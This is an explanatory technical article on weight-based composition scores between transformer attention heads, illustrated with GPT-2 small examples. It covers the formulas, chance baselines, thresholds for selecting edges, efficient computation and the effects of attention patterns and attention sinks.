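# What weight-only composition scores between attention heads miss: attention patterns, normalization and MLP layers

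## How attention heads pass information to one another

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer's attention heads are small units that copy information from one token's position to another's. A head in a later layer can use information that a head in an earlier layer copied. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps that a person can follow, and much of what they have worked out about these models consists of chains of heads connected in this way.

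A composition score is a quick way to look for such chains. It is a single number, computed from the product of two heads' weight matrices, that measures how strongly the later head could use the earlier head's output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) introduced it for very small models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Because the score is computed from the weights alone, without running the model on any text, a high score doesn't show that the model ever uses the connection.

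### The residual stream and the matrices of a head

At every token position, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, the vector has 768 entries. It starts as an embedding, which encodes the token and its position. Each component computes an output from the stream and adds it back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and all outputs so far. A component "writes" by adding to the stream and "reads" by multiplying the stream by an input matrix. An edge is the direct connection from one writer to one input of one reader.

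GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all. Each head works with vectors of only 64 entries and has four weight matrices, which combine into two products:

| Matrix | Shape | Role |
|---|---|---|
| $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ | 64 × 768 | turn the stream into a query, a key and a value |
| $W_O$ | 768 × 64 | turns the head's result back into a stream-sized vector |
| $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$ | 768 × 768, rank at most 64 | determines where the head attends |
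| $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ | 768 × 768, rank at most 64 | determines what the head copies and how it writes it |

Write $x_i$ for the stream at position $i$, as a column. The head scores each position $j$ up to and including $i$, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. These weights are the attention pattern. The output at $i$ is a weighted sum over the positions:

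$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{64}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

Because its weight matrices have low rank, a head can write into at most 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions, and each of its inputs can read from at most 64. Elhage and colleagues point out that two heads can therefore easily use separate directions and pass nothing to each other. To check whether they do, one multiplies the writer's output weights by the reader's input weights. Elhage and colleagues call the product a virtual weight because it acts like a direct connection between two components, which may be many layers apart.

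Layer normalization rescales the stream just before a component reads it. For the vector at each position, it subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned constant and adds a learned bias. Every step except the division is a fixed operation that can be folded into the weights that follow. The divisor depends on the vector itself, so the factor by which the division rescales the stream, called the normalization gain, varies across positions and texts.

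In every layer of the model, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) follows the attention heads and processes each token position separately. One matrix expands the normalized stream from 768 to 3,072 numbers. A nonlinear function, GeLU, then leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and reduces large negative ones to nearly zero, and a second matrix brings the result back to 768 numbers. Because GeLU is nonlinear, no single matrix can reproduce the MLP's output on all inputs.

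### Three ways for one head to feed another

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, give a convenient example. After the single token "N", GPT-2 predicts common continuations such as "athan" or "ancy". After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N" it is far more confident of "athan". The simplest mechanism for this needs two heads:

1. A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, attends from each position to the one just before it and copies information about the token there. The stream at "athan" now holds a record that "N" came before.
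2. An induction head, in a later layer, attends from the final "N" to the position that holds this record, and copies the token it finds there, "athan", towards the output.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that came after the previous occurrence of the current token, and it must raise that token's probability. Because the tokens are random, a head could not meet this definition by memorizing common word pairs.

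The previous-token head affects the induction head through its keys. A head has two other inputs, which gives three kinds of composition. With $a$ for the writer and $b$ for the reader, the products are:

- Query composition, $(W_{QK}^{b})^{\top} W_{OV}^{a}$: the writer changes what the reader looks for.
- Key composition, $W_{QK}^{b}\, W_{OV}^{a}$: the writer changes which positions match the reader's search.
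- Value composition, $W_{OV}^{b}\, W_{OV}^{a}$: the writer changes what the reader copies once it has attended.

A composition score is the size of one of these products relative to the sizes of its two factors. It is judged against the value expected by chance.

The transpose in the query formula is easy to leave out by mistake. It comes from the attention score $x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j$, where the query side is on the left. If the query-side input is the writer's output $W_{OV}^{a} x_k$, where $k$ is the position the writer attended to, the score becomes $x_k^{\top} (W_{OV}^{a})^{\top} W_{QK}^{b}\, x_j$. The product in the middle is the transpose of the matrix in the query formula, so the two have the same Frobenius norm. Substituting the writer's output on the right instead gives the key formula, which has no transpose. Leaving the transpose out of the query formula turns it into the key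 formula, so a table of scores whose query and key columns agree exactly almost certainly contains this mistake.

The composition formulas are also easy to get wrong in code. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) note in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* that many implementations store token vectors as rows, which reverses the order of multiplication. The OV matrix is then $W_V W_O$ and the QK matrix is $W_Q W_K^{\top}$. The query product becomes $W_{OV}^{a} W_{QK}^{b}$ and the key product becomes $W_{OV}^{a} (W_{QK}^{b})^{\top}$, so the transpose is now in the key product instead of the query product.

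In the "Nathan" example, let $i$ be the final "N" and $j$ the position of "athan", so that $j-1$ is the first "N". If the previous-token head puts all its attention on $j-1$, it adds this term to the induction head's attention score (before the division by $\sqrt{64}$):

$$x_i^{\top}\, W_{QK}^{b}\, W_{OV}^{a}\, x_{j-1}$$

Both vectors contain the embedding of "N". The term is large and positive if the product in the middle pairs each token with itself, which a large product does not necessarily do. Elhage and colleagues made this point about their two-layer model. After identifying its induction heads by their high key composition, they found that the eigenvalues of the key-composition term, traced back to the tokens, were overwhelmingly positive, as matching requires.

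Even in a two-layer model without MLP layers, the edge from the previous-token head to the induction heads is only part of the mechanism. After publication, Elhage and colleagues found a bug in the code behind their diagram of composition scores. In the corrected version, that edge remained important, but two of the induction heads also drew on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the simplest account of induction in another two-layer model without MLP layers. They kept only the paths that this account needs, fed every other path into the induction heads from an unrelated text, and measured how much the model's loss on each token changed. The simple account explained 28.2% of the induction heads' effect. Adding paths through the other first-layer heads, while restricting the previous-token head's input to the one token before, raised the figure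 to 48.6%.

### Indirect objects, and how patching works

The second example is an ordinary English sentence, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named this task indirect object identification (IOI) and traced how GPT-2 small performs it. They measured the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

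They found the responsible heads by patching. In activation patching, the model runs on the sentence above, then on a version with three unrelated names, and then on the original sentence again with one head's output replaced by its value from the second run. If the logit difference drops sharply, the head was carrying information the task needs. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, makes the replacement only along chosen paths. For example, the query input of one later head can receive the replaced output while its other inputs receive the original. *The Same But Different* (2024), a comparison of models trained in different languages, describes path patching as the most standard and widely accepted technique in the field.

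The result was a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. The usual notation gives layer and head, both counted from zero, so 4.11 is head 11 of layer 4.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | copy information about the first "John" to the next token, "went" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | attend from the second "John" to the first and write its position |
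| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | attend from the second "John" to "went" and signal the same repetition |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | attend from the last token to the second "John" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | attend from the last token to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | attend like name movers but lower the score of the name they attend to |
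| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | take over the copying when the name movers are knocked out |

This circuit contains all three kinds of composition. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 affect the keys of induction heads 5.5 and 6.9. Duplicate-token and induction heads affect the values of the S-inhibition heads by passing on the position of the first "John" more than the name itself. The S-inhibition heads affect the queries of the name movers.

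An induction head can also form by query composition. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes this version, in which a duplicate-token head writes the position of the current token's earlier copy and the induction head uses that position in its query. Wang and colleagues looked for such an effect on the queries of the induction heads in GPT-2 small and found nothing significant.

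The circuit is a good test of composition scores because Wang and colleagues found it by intervention. They say they did not have time to check for key composition in the weights, so their method does not guarantee that the scores will agree with the circuit. More recently, *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) split the weights of head 4.11 into components and edited some of them, which reduced the head's attention to the previous token at many positions. The paper also traces the link from the previous-token heads to induction head 5.5.

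The circuit is also an imperfect benchmark for composition scores. On its own, it reproduces 87% of the full model's logit difference, but a search for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently found a discrepancy of 3.09, nearly as large as the logit difference itself. Other parts of the model evidently contribute, so a high-scoring edge outside the circuit's 26 heads may still have an effect, on this task or another. The circuit's "direct" paths also run through any MLP layers between the two heads, so they include more than the edge a composition score describes.

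The task also does not determine which circuit a model learns. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models on a symbolic version of IOI, and a model with one layer and two heads solved it perfectly. Heads in the same layer cannot compose with each other, so this model solved the task without composition.

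### Why use the weights alone

Patching results apply to the particular prompts tested. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat the dataset as part of the definition of the behaviour under study, because a component can behave quite differently on different kinds of text. Patching every connection between heads is also slow. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of an earlier-layer and a later-layer head, which gives 28,512 edges when the later head's query, key and value inputs are counted separately. Wang and colleagues averaged each path over more than 200 pairs of prompts. At that rate, a full survey for one type of sentence would take over 5.7 million patched comparisons.

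The matrix products cover every edge at once and need no prompts. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, describe the larger ambition as moving from explaining a model's behavior on one example to reasoning about the model more broadly. Some evidence suggests that the weights contain the relevant information. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that heads with the induction attention pattern had stronger key composition with earlier previous-token heads than other heads in the same layers did (all p ≤ 0.0083). That is a difference between groups of heads, though, and someone with a list of scores has to judge edges one at a time.

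### What Elhage and colleagues set aside

For most of their paper, Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with attention heads and no MLP layers, a simplification they call very dramatic and "a major weakness of our work". MLP layers hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many attention heads interact with them, so they estimate that less than a third of the parameters can be understood while ignoring MLP layers. They also left out biases, which can be folded into the weights, and layer normalization. They considered these omissions more superficial because layer normalization can be merged into the neighbouring weights "up to a variable scaling".

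Composition scores were first computed in a two-layer model with no MLP layers, so ignoring MLP layers introduced no error there. The model did have layer normalization, so leaving that out was an approximation. In GPT-2 small, both omissions are approximations, and six MLP layers sit between a head in layer 4 and a head in layer 10. Yamagiwa and colleagues list both omissions among the limitations of their newer measure, which also compares heads by their weights.

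The composition score uses only the weights, so it omits the heads' attention patterns. In the full expression for value composition, Elhage and colleagues pair the product $W_{OV}^{b} W_{OV}^{a}$ with a product of the two heads' attention patterns, $A^{b} A^{a}$, which determines which tokens the information travels between.

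## Computing a composition score and choosing a threshold

Let $W$ be the writer's OV matrix and $R$ the matrix through which the reader takes in the writer's output. The composition score is

$$C = \frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F}$$

where the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. As in the three products above, $R$ is the reader's QK matrix for a key edge, the transpose of that matrix for a query edge and the reader's OV matrix for a value edge.

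For a key edge, Wang (2026) explains in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* why the full QK matrix is better than $W_K$ alone. (This is Richard Zhe Wang, not the first author of the IOI study.) A head may have a key direction that its queries never match, so nothing written there can change its attention. $W_K$ alone would count that direction in full, while the QK matrix gives it a weight near zero.

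### The score as an average of squared cosines

The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into parts that each read along one direction, multiply by a gain and write along another direction:

$$R = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}, \qquad W = \sum_\ell \tau_\ell\, y_\ell z_\ell^{\top}$$

The $v_k$ are the reader's input directions and the $y_\ell$ are the writer's output directions. All of these vectors have length one, and the vectors within each set are perpendicular to each other. Multiplying the two sums gives

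$$RW = \sum_{k,\ell} \sigma_k \tau_\ell \cos\theta_{k\ell}\; u_k z_\ell^{\top}$$

where $\theta_{k\ell}$ is the angle between $v_k$ and $y_\ell$. The matrices $u_k z_\ell^{\top}$ have norm one and are perpendicular to each other when read as long lists of entries, so the squared norm of the sum is the sum of the squared coefficients. By the same argument, $\|R\|_F^2 = \sum_k \sigma_k^2$ and $\|W\|_F^2 = \sum_\ell \tau_\ell^2$. Dividing gives

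$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\, q_\ell \cos^2\theta_{k\ell}, \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}, \quad q_\ell = \frac{\tau_\ell^2}{\sum_j \tau_j^2}$$

*Thoughts on Formalizing Composition* (Lieberum, 2022) derives the numerator in this form, and Wang proves the full identity. The shares $p_k$ sum to one, as do the $q_\ell$, so $C^2$ is a weighted average of squared cosines. A pair of directions gets a large weight only if the reader strongly amplifies one and the writer writes strongly along the other.

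$C$ is 0 when everything the writer writes is perpendicular to everything the reader reads. It reaches 1 only if each matrix has a single direction and those directions coincide. Attention heads that spread their gain over many directions always score well below 1. For example, two heads with 64 equal gains each and the same 64 directions score $C = 0.125$.

Nick Turner and Jack Strand proposed a different denominator, which Lieberum describes. They sort both lists of gains from largest to smallest, multiply them in pairs and take the square root of the sum of the products' squares. Two identical heads with equal gains would then score 1, which is easier to interpret. But a reader that reads every direction of the stream equally would also score 1 with every writer. Under the usual formula, that reader scores $C^2 = 1/d$, the chance level derived below, where $d$ is the width of the stream.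 Wang defends the usual denominator against a similar alternative by arguing that a pair coupled equally over every direction has no selective connection to find.

### White noise in place of data

The score involves no text, but it does make an assumption about the writer's input. Let $n$ be a vector of white noise, meaning that its entries are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance one. Then the average of $nn^{\top}$ is the identity matrix, and

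$$\mathbb{E}\,\|RWn\|^2 = \operatorname{tr}\!\left(W^{\top}R^{\top}RW\;\mathbb{E}[nn^{\top}]\right) = \operatorname{tr}\!\left(W^{\top}R^{\top}RW\right) = \|RW\|_F^2$$

The numerator of $C$ is therefore the root-mean-square size of the signal after it passes through both matrices, when the writer's input is white noise. Key and query edges contribute to an attention score, which is a single number. If the stream on the other side of the score is a second, independent noise vector $m$, the average of $(m^{\top}RWn)^2$ is again $\|RW\|_F^2$, so the numerator is the root-mean-square amount that the edge adds to the score before the division by $\sqrt{64}$.

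The same calculation applied to the denominator gives a convenient way to read the score:

$$d\,C^2 = \frac{\|RW\|_F^2 \,/\, \|W\|_F^2}{\|R\|_F^2 \,/\, d}$$

The numerator is the factor by which the reader multiplies the mean square of the writer's output, and the denominator is the same factor for white noise. If $d\,C^2$ is 2, the reader responds twice as strongly, in squared terms, to this writer's output as to noise.

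Real residual streams are far from white. Wang reports that in GPT-Neo-125M, a model as wide as GPT-2 small, a single dimension holds 43% of the stream's variance, compared with 0.13% per dimension for white noise. Scores that use measured inputs replace the identity matrix in the derivation with the average of $xx^{\top}$ over real inputs $x$. Without that correction, a direction in the writer head's input that almost never varies on real text counts as much as one that varies constantly.

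### What cancels and what does not

If training shrinks a writer's OV matrix to a hundredth of its size, the edge delivers a hundredth of the signal, but $C$ is unchanged because $\|RW\|_F$ and $\|W\|_F$ fall by the same factor. Shrinking the reader's matrix also leaves $C$ unchanged. A high score therefore means that two heads are well aligned, but the writer's output may still be negligible beside the rest of the residual stream.

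A writer can also affect attention in a fourth way. It writes at every position, so its output can enter the reader's query and key at once, through the product $(W_{OV}^{a})^{\top} W_{QK}^{b} W_{OV}^{a}$. Wang proves that the normalized score of this term can't exceed the key score or the query score. Across the 9,504 head pairs of GPT-2 small, it is at most 0.35 times the smaller of the two, which is a reason not to score the term separately. However, the unnormalized term contains the writer's matrix twice, so doubling the writer's output quadruples the term, and no normalized score reflects this.

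Rotating a head's 64 internal coordinates also leaves $C$ unchanged, as it should, because the rotation has no effect on the stream. Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between $R$ and $W$ does generally change $C$, because the product stays the same but the two norms usually don't. They also found that $C$ changes substantially under the standard preprocessing that simplifies a model's weights before analysis, so scores from differently prepared weights are not comparable. Wang folds the fixed parts of layer normalization into the readers and removes from each writer the component that normalization would delete anyway.

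### The chance level and the z-score

To find the score expected by chance, keep both heads' gains as they are and rotate the writer's output directions at random, as one rigid set. Each $y_\ell$ is then equally likely to point anywhere. Its squared components along any $d$ perpendicular axes sum to one and have the same average, so the average squared cosine with any fixed $v_k$ is $1/d$. Since $C^2$ is a weighted average of such terms,

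$$\mathbb{E}[C^2] = \frac{1}{d}$$

whatever the gains are. For GPT-2 small this is $1/768$, or about 0.0013, which corresponds to a $C$ of about 0.036. Elhage and colleagues subtracted an average that they had measured on random matrices of the same shape. The exact value makes that sampling unnecessary.

How far $C^2$ strays from $1/d$ does depend on the gains. Wang gives the exact variance, which in terms of the shares $p_k$ and $q_\ell$ is

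$$\operatorname{Var}[C^2] = \frac{2}{(d-1)(d+2)}\left(\sum_k p_k^2 - \frac{1}{d}\right)\left(\sum_\ell q_\ell^2 - \frac{1}{d}\right), \qquad z = \frac{C^2 - 1/d}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}[C^2]}}$$

The sum $\sum_k p_k^2$ measures how concentrated the reader's gain is. It equals $1/64$ for 64 equal gains and 1 when one direction has all the gain. Chance scores spread more widely for heads with concentrated gain because fewer angles enter the average. For pairs of heads, the chance distribution is close to normal. Wang checked this by applying 4,000 random rotations to one pair in GPT-2 small, with head 4.7 as writer and head 8.10 as reader.

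### Two heads that share one direction

Suppose two heads have GPT-2 small's dimensions and 64 equal gains each, so that every $p_k$ and $q_\ell$ is $1/64$. Suppose also that some of the writer's output directions coincide exactly with input directions of the reader, and that the rest are perpendicular to all of the reader's input directions. Each shared direction then adds $1/64^2 \approx 0.00024$ to $C^2$. The standard deviation of $C^2$ under random rotation is about 0.000026.

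| Shared directions | $C^2$ | $C$ | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −49 |
| 1 | 0.00024 | 0.016 | −40 |
| 5 | 0.00122 | 0.035 | −3.1 |
| 6 | 0.00146 | 0.038 | +6.2 |
| 64 | 0.01563 | 0.125 | +543 |

Two randomly oriented heads have many slight overlaps, which together equal the overlap from 5.3 shared directions. A pair that shares exactly one direction scores 40 standard deviations lower. But the reader still receives everything the writer outputs along that direction, and one direction is enough to carry a signal such as "this name has appeared before". If the writer's output on real text lies mainly along the shared direction, nearly all of it reaches the reader.

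In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) studied pairs of heads in GPT-2 small that the IOI work had already shown to interact. The S-inhibition heads signal to name mover 9.9 mostly through one direction each, and duplicate-token head 3.0 signals to the S-inhibition heads through two directions. The ordinary composition scores of these pairs were not reliably higher than those of random heads.

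Merullo and colleagues then split each writer into its 64 single-direction parts and scored the parts separately. With name mover 9.9, one part of head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above the average part. The table's one-direction pair shows why splitting helps. The part of the writer that uses the shared direction has $C^2 = 1/64$, 12 times the chance level, while the other 63 parts score zero. Splitting doesn't always expose a connection, though. Merullo and colleagues found no such outlier for the key edge from previous-token head 4.11 to induction head 5.5.

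Unequal gains can produce the opposite error, a high score for two heads that share only one direction. If that direction holds half of the squared gain on each side, it alone contributes 0.25 to $C^2$, more than 190 times the chance level, even though real text may not use it. Yamagiwa and colleagues object to the score because a few dominant directions can outweigh the overlap of all the others. Their alternative, the projection kernel, treats all 64 gains as equal.

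### Why chance is a poor threshold

An obvious rule would be to keep every edge that scores at least two standard deviations above chance. Wang computed $z$ for every head-to-head edge in seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Depending on the model, 70–89% of head pairs, averaged over the three inputs, lie more than two standard deviations from chance in one direction or the other. The table gives some of the results as percentages above / below chance by at least that margin:

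| Model | Key | Query | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, random weights | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| GPT-2 small | 55 / 34 | 61 / 27 | 25 / 65 |
| GPT-2 large | 63 / 23 | 70 / 15 | 32 / 51 |
| Pythia-160m, after 1,000 training steps | 61 / 0 | 73 / 0 | 15 / 7 |
| Pythia-160m, fully trained | 50 / 27 | 65 / 16 | 21 / 63 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84 / 4 | 50 / 10 | 31 / 50 |

In GPT-2 small, 47% of edges lie above chance by this margin, so the rule would keep about 13,400 of them. The random-weights row shows that the chance level is right. The problem is that the comparison tests whether two heads are oriented at random to each other, and after training hardly any are. In Pythia-160m, most key and query edges rose above chance within the first thousand training steps.

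The test is also extremely sensitive. For the pair 4.7 and 8.10, one standard deviation is only about 3% of the chance level, so a $C^2$ about 6% above chance would pass. That pair has a $z$ of 15.7, but its $C^2$ is only about 1.4 times the chance level. Trained heads also have much in common that is unrelated to any particular connection. For example, nearly all of them read the token embedding, and heads in nearby layers tend to use similar parts of the stream. A pair can therefore easily pass a test against random orientation and still be unremarkable among the pairs in its own model.

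Wang calls pairs that score below chance "avoidant" and finds that they appear later in training than high-scoring pairs. Most value edges in GPT-2 small are avoidant, and why they outnumber the high-scoring ones is an open question. The one-direction example would also count as avoidant, so a strongly negative $z$ doesn't prove that nothing passes between the heads.

### Selecting edges against similar edges

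Wang therefore selects edges by comparing each one with others of its kind:

1. Group the candidate edges by the reader's input (query, key or value) and by the number of layers between writer and reader. GPT-2 small has 3 × 11 = 33 groups.
2. In each group, find the median score and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the scores from that median. Compute a robust z-score for each edge:

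$$z_{\text{robust}} = \frac{C - \text{median}}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

3. Convert it to a p-value, the probability that a normal variable would be at least this high. The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the scores are normally distributed.
4. For each of the three inputs, sort its 9,504 p-values from smallest to largest. Find the last rank $k$ at which the p-value is no greater than $0.05 \times k / 9504$, and keep the first $k$ edges.

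The last step is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for running many tests at once. It is meant to keep the expected share of false discoveries among the selected edges at or below 5%. In GPT-2 small it selects 1,051 of the 28,512 candidates, or 3.7%. The resulting cutoffs are 2.8 to 3.2 robust standard deviations above the median.

The median and the MAD matter because a few very high scores barely change them. When Wang used the mean and standard deviation instead, the strong edges inflated the estimated spread by up to five times, and 61% of the selected edges dropped out. Estimating the spread from the interquartile range made little difference. It selected 987 edges, 986 of which were among the original 1,051.

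A "false discovery" here is an edge whose score belongs to the ordinary bulk of its group. The 5% limit therefore allows about 53 such edges among the 1,051 in the GPT-2 small list. It does not restrict how many of the 1,051 are inert, meaning that removing them would hardly change the model's output. Wang describes the selected edges as potential connectivity and leaves open which of them carry information on real text.

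The procedure assumes that exceptional edges are rare within each group and that the remaining scores are roughly normal. If most edges in a group were real connections, the median would rise and few would stand out. Nearly every head reads the token embedding, so Wang selects no edges from it.

In GPT-2 small, the median composition score is above chance for key and query edges but below chance for value edges. The same $C$ can therefore be ordinary for a key edge and exceptional for a value edge, so ranking all edges together by raw score is not equivalent to selecting within each group. Recording the robust z-score beside each $C$ is more informative than recording $C$ alone.

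Even with this threshold, the list can be too long to test edge by edge. In Pythia-6.9B, the procedure keeps 115,793 of about 1.5 million candidates. The procedure can also miss edges that matter. Two heads that share a single direction, as in the example above, would score far below the typical pair, so no rule that keeps only high scores would select them. Lowering the cutoff enough to include them would also add thousands of ordinary edges. Scoring the writer's 64 parts separately, as Merullo and colleagues did, is a better way to look for such pairs.

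### Computing all the scores quickly

Multiplying two 768 × 768 matrices takes about 450 million multiplications, and GPT-2 small has 28,512 edges. Wang avoids the large products by keeping each head's matrices in factored form. For a key edge, the only step that involves the full width of the stream is the 64 × 64 product $X = W_K^{b} W_O^{a}$. The numerator is then

$$\|W_{QK}^{b} W_{OV}^{a}\|_F^2 = \operatorname{tr}\!\left(X^{\top} g_Q^{b}\, X\, g_V^{a}\right)$$

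with $g_Q = W_Q W_Q^{\top}$ and $g_V = W_V W_V^{\top}$, both 64 × 64. To derive this, write the squared norm as the trace of the product's transpose times the product, then move the last factor, $W_V^{a}$, to the front. The other two inputs need only substitutions:

| Input | $X$ | Matrix in place of $g_Q^{b}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Query | $W_Q^{b} W_O^{a}$ | $g_K^{b} = W_K^{b} (W_K^{b})^{\top}$ |
| Value | $W_V^{b} W_O^{a}$ | $g_O^{b} = (W_O^{b})^{\top} W_O^{b}$ |

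The norms in the denominator come from the same small matrices, since $\|W_{QK}\|_F^2 = \operatorname{tr}(g_Q g_K)$ and $\|W_{OV}\|_F^2 = \operatorname{tr}(g_O g_V)$. Each head's four $g$ matrices can be computed once and reused for every edge. They also give the sums of squared shares in the z-score. The writer's sum, for example, is $\sum_\ell q_\ell^2 = \operatorname{tr}\!\left((g_O g_V)^2\right) / \left(\operatorname{tr}(g_O g_V)\right)^2$.

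The result is exact, and the largest step for each edge takes 1/144 as much computation as the direct product in GPT-2 small and 1/1,024 as much in Pythia-6.9B. On one consumer graphics card, computing all the head-to-head scores takes 0.1 seconds for GPT-2 small and 14 seconds for Pythia-6.9B. Wang's full maps, which also cover individual MLP neurons, take 15 seconds and 11 minutes, respectively. Saving memory matters just as much for Pythia-6.9B, whose full matrices would take 137 GB to store. *Autonomy-of-Heads* (2026) applies the same rearrangement to the norms and inner products of QK matrices, and estimates a 32-fold speedup for Qwen3-8B over constructing the full matrices.

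Moving a factor from one end of a product to the other preserves the trace but not, in general, the Frobenius norm. Elhage and colleagues' diagram of composition scores was wrong because their code moved a factor this way inside the norm. Comparing the scores of a few edges with scores computed directly from the product $RW$ would catch the error. A randomly initialized model is a useful test of the z-scores, because correct code should put about 2% of its edges more than two standard deviations from the mean on each side.

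## What attention patterns do to an edge

A composition score is computed from two fixed weight matrices, but whether anything passes between the heads also depends on where each head attends, which the model recomputes for every input. The same edge can therefore determine a prediction on one input and have no effect on another. Splitting the reading head's attention score into terms with and without the writing head's output shows what the composition score leaves out.

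### The attention score in four terms

Take a writer $a$ and a later reader $b$. At position $i$, the writer averages its inputs, using its attention weights, and multiplies the average by its OV matrix:

$$\text{output}^{a}_i = W_{OV}^{a}\, u_i, \qquad u_i = \sum_{k \le i} A^{a}_{ik}\, x'_k$$

Here $x'_k$ is the stream at position $k$ at the point where the writer reads it. The stream that reaches the reader is the writer's output plus everything else, $x_i = \bar{x}_i + W_{OV}^{a} u_i$. The attention score is linear in the query-side vector and in the key-side vector, so Wang substitutes this sum on both sides and gets four terms:

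$$\sqrt{64}\;\text{score}_{ij} = \underbrace{\bar{x}_i^{\top} W_{QK}^{b}\, \bar{x}_j}_{\text{without the writer}} + \underbrace{\bar{x}_i^{\top} W_{QK}^{b} W_{OV}^{a}\, u_j}_{\text{key edge}} + \underbrace{u_i^{\top} (W_{OV}^{a})^{\top} W_{QK}^{b}\, \bar{x}_j}_{\text{query edge}} + \underbrace{u_i^{\top} (W_{OV}^{a})^{\top} W_{QK}^{b} W_{OV}^{a}\, u_j}_{\text{both at once}}$$

Layer normalization multiplies the whole sum by the gains of positions $i$ and $j$, which doesn't change the split. A value edge adds $\sum_j A^{b}_{ij}\, W_{OV}^{b} W_{OV}^{a}\, u_j$ to the reader's output and doesn't affect the attention score.

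| Edge | Fixed after training | Recomputed on every input |
|---|---|---|
| Key | $W_{QK}^{b} W_{OV}^{a}$ | the rest of the stream on the query side, $\bar{x}_i$; the writer's averaged input, $u_j$ |
| Query | $(W_{QK}^{b})^{\top} W_{OV}^{a}$ | the rest of the stream on the key side, $\bar{x}_j$; the writer's averaged input, $u_i$ |
| Value | $W_{OV}^{b} W_{OV}^{a}$ | the reader's attention weights, $A^{b}_{ij}$; the writer's averaged input, $u_j$ |

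The composition score contains only the middle column. It replaces the vectors in the last column with white noise and omits the attention weights.

In the "Nathan" example, the previous-token head attends from "athan" to the first "N", so the key at "athan" records that "N" came before. If another head had the same OV matrix but attended from each token to itself, its key edge to the induction head would have the same composition score. But the record of "N" would be at "N" itself, so the induction head would attend there and copy "N" instead of "athan".

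The first term can differ from the score the reader would compute without the writer, because heads and MLP layers between the two may have used the writer's output, and their own outputs are part of $\bar{x}$. The split isolates the direct edge and does not measure indirect routes.

### Writers that attend to a sink

Softmax weights always sum to one, so a head can't attend to nothing. Elhage and colleagues noticed that when the current token had no earlier copy, their induction heads attended to the special token at the start of the text and did nothing. Researchers now use the term "attention sink" for a position that receives a disproportionate share of attention. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models.

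A writer that attends to a sink writes almost nothing if the sink's value vector is small. Let $v_k = W_{OV}^{a} x'_k$, let $s$ be the sink and let $V_{\max}$ be the length of the longest value vector. If the head puts a share $1-\epsilon$ of its attention on the sink, then

$$\|\text{output}_i\| \le (1-\epsilon)\,\|v_s\| + \epsilon\, V_{\max}$$

If a head puts 97% of its attention on a sink token whose value vector is a tenth as long as the longest one, its output is at most 13% as long as that longest vector. The composition score stays the same, because the OV matrix is the same whatever the attention pattern.

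*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs et al., 2026) proves a bound in the other direction. If the output has norm at most $\delta$, then $\|v_s\| \le (\delta + \epsilon V_{\max})/(1-\epsilon)$. A head that puts nearly all its attention on one position and writes nothing must therefore have a small value vector there, because the other tokens have too little weight to cancel a large one.

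A head's attention pattern alone doesn't show that the head is idle. Fesser and colleagues found two kinds of sink in DINOv2-G, a vision transformer. Some sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length. Setting these vectors to zero made little difference to the model's final representations, but replacing them with ordinary value vectors disrupted those representations. Other sinks, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of normal length, and heads that attended to them added nearly the same vector at every position, which Fesser and colleagues call broadcasting. Their evidence from pretrained models comes from vision transformers, in which every position can attend to every other, so the proportions of the two kinds of sink may differ in language models.

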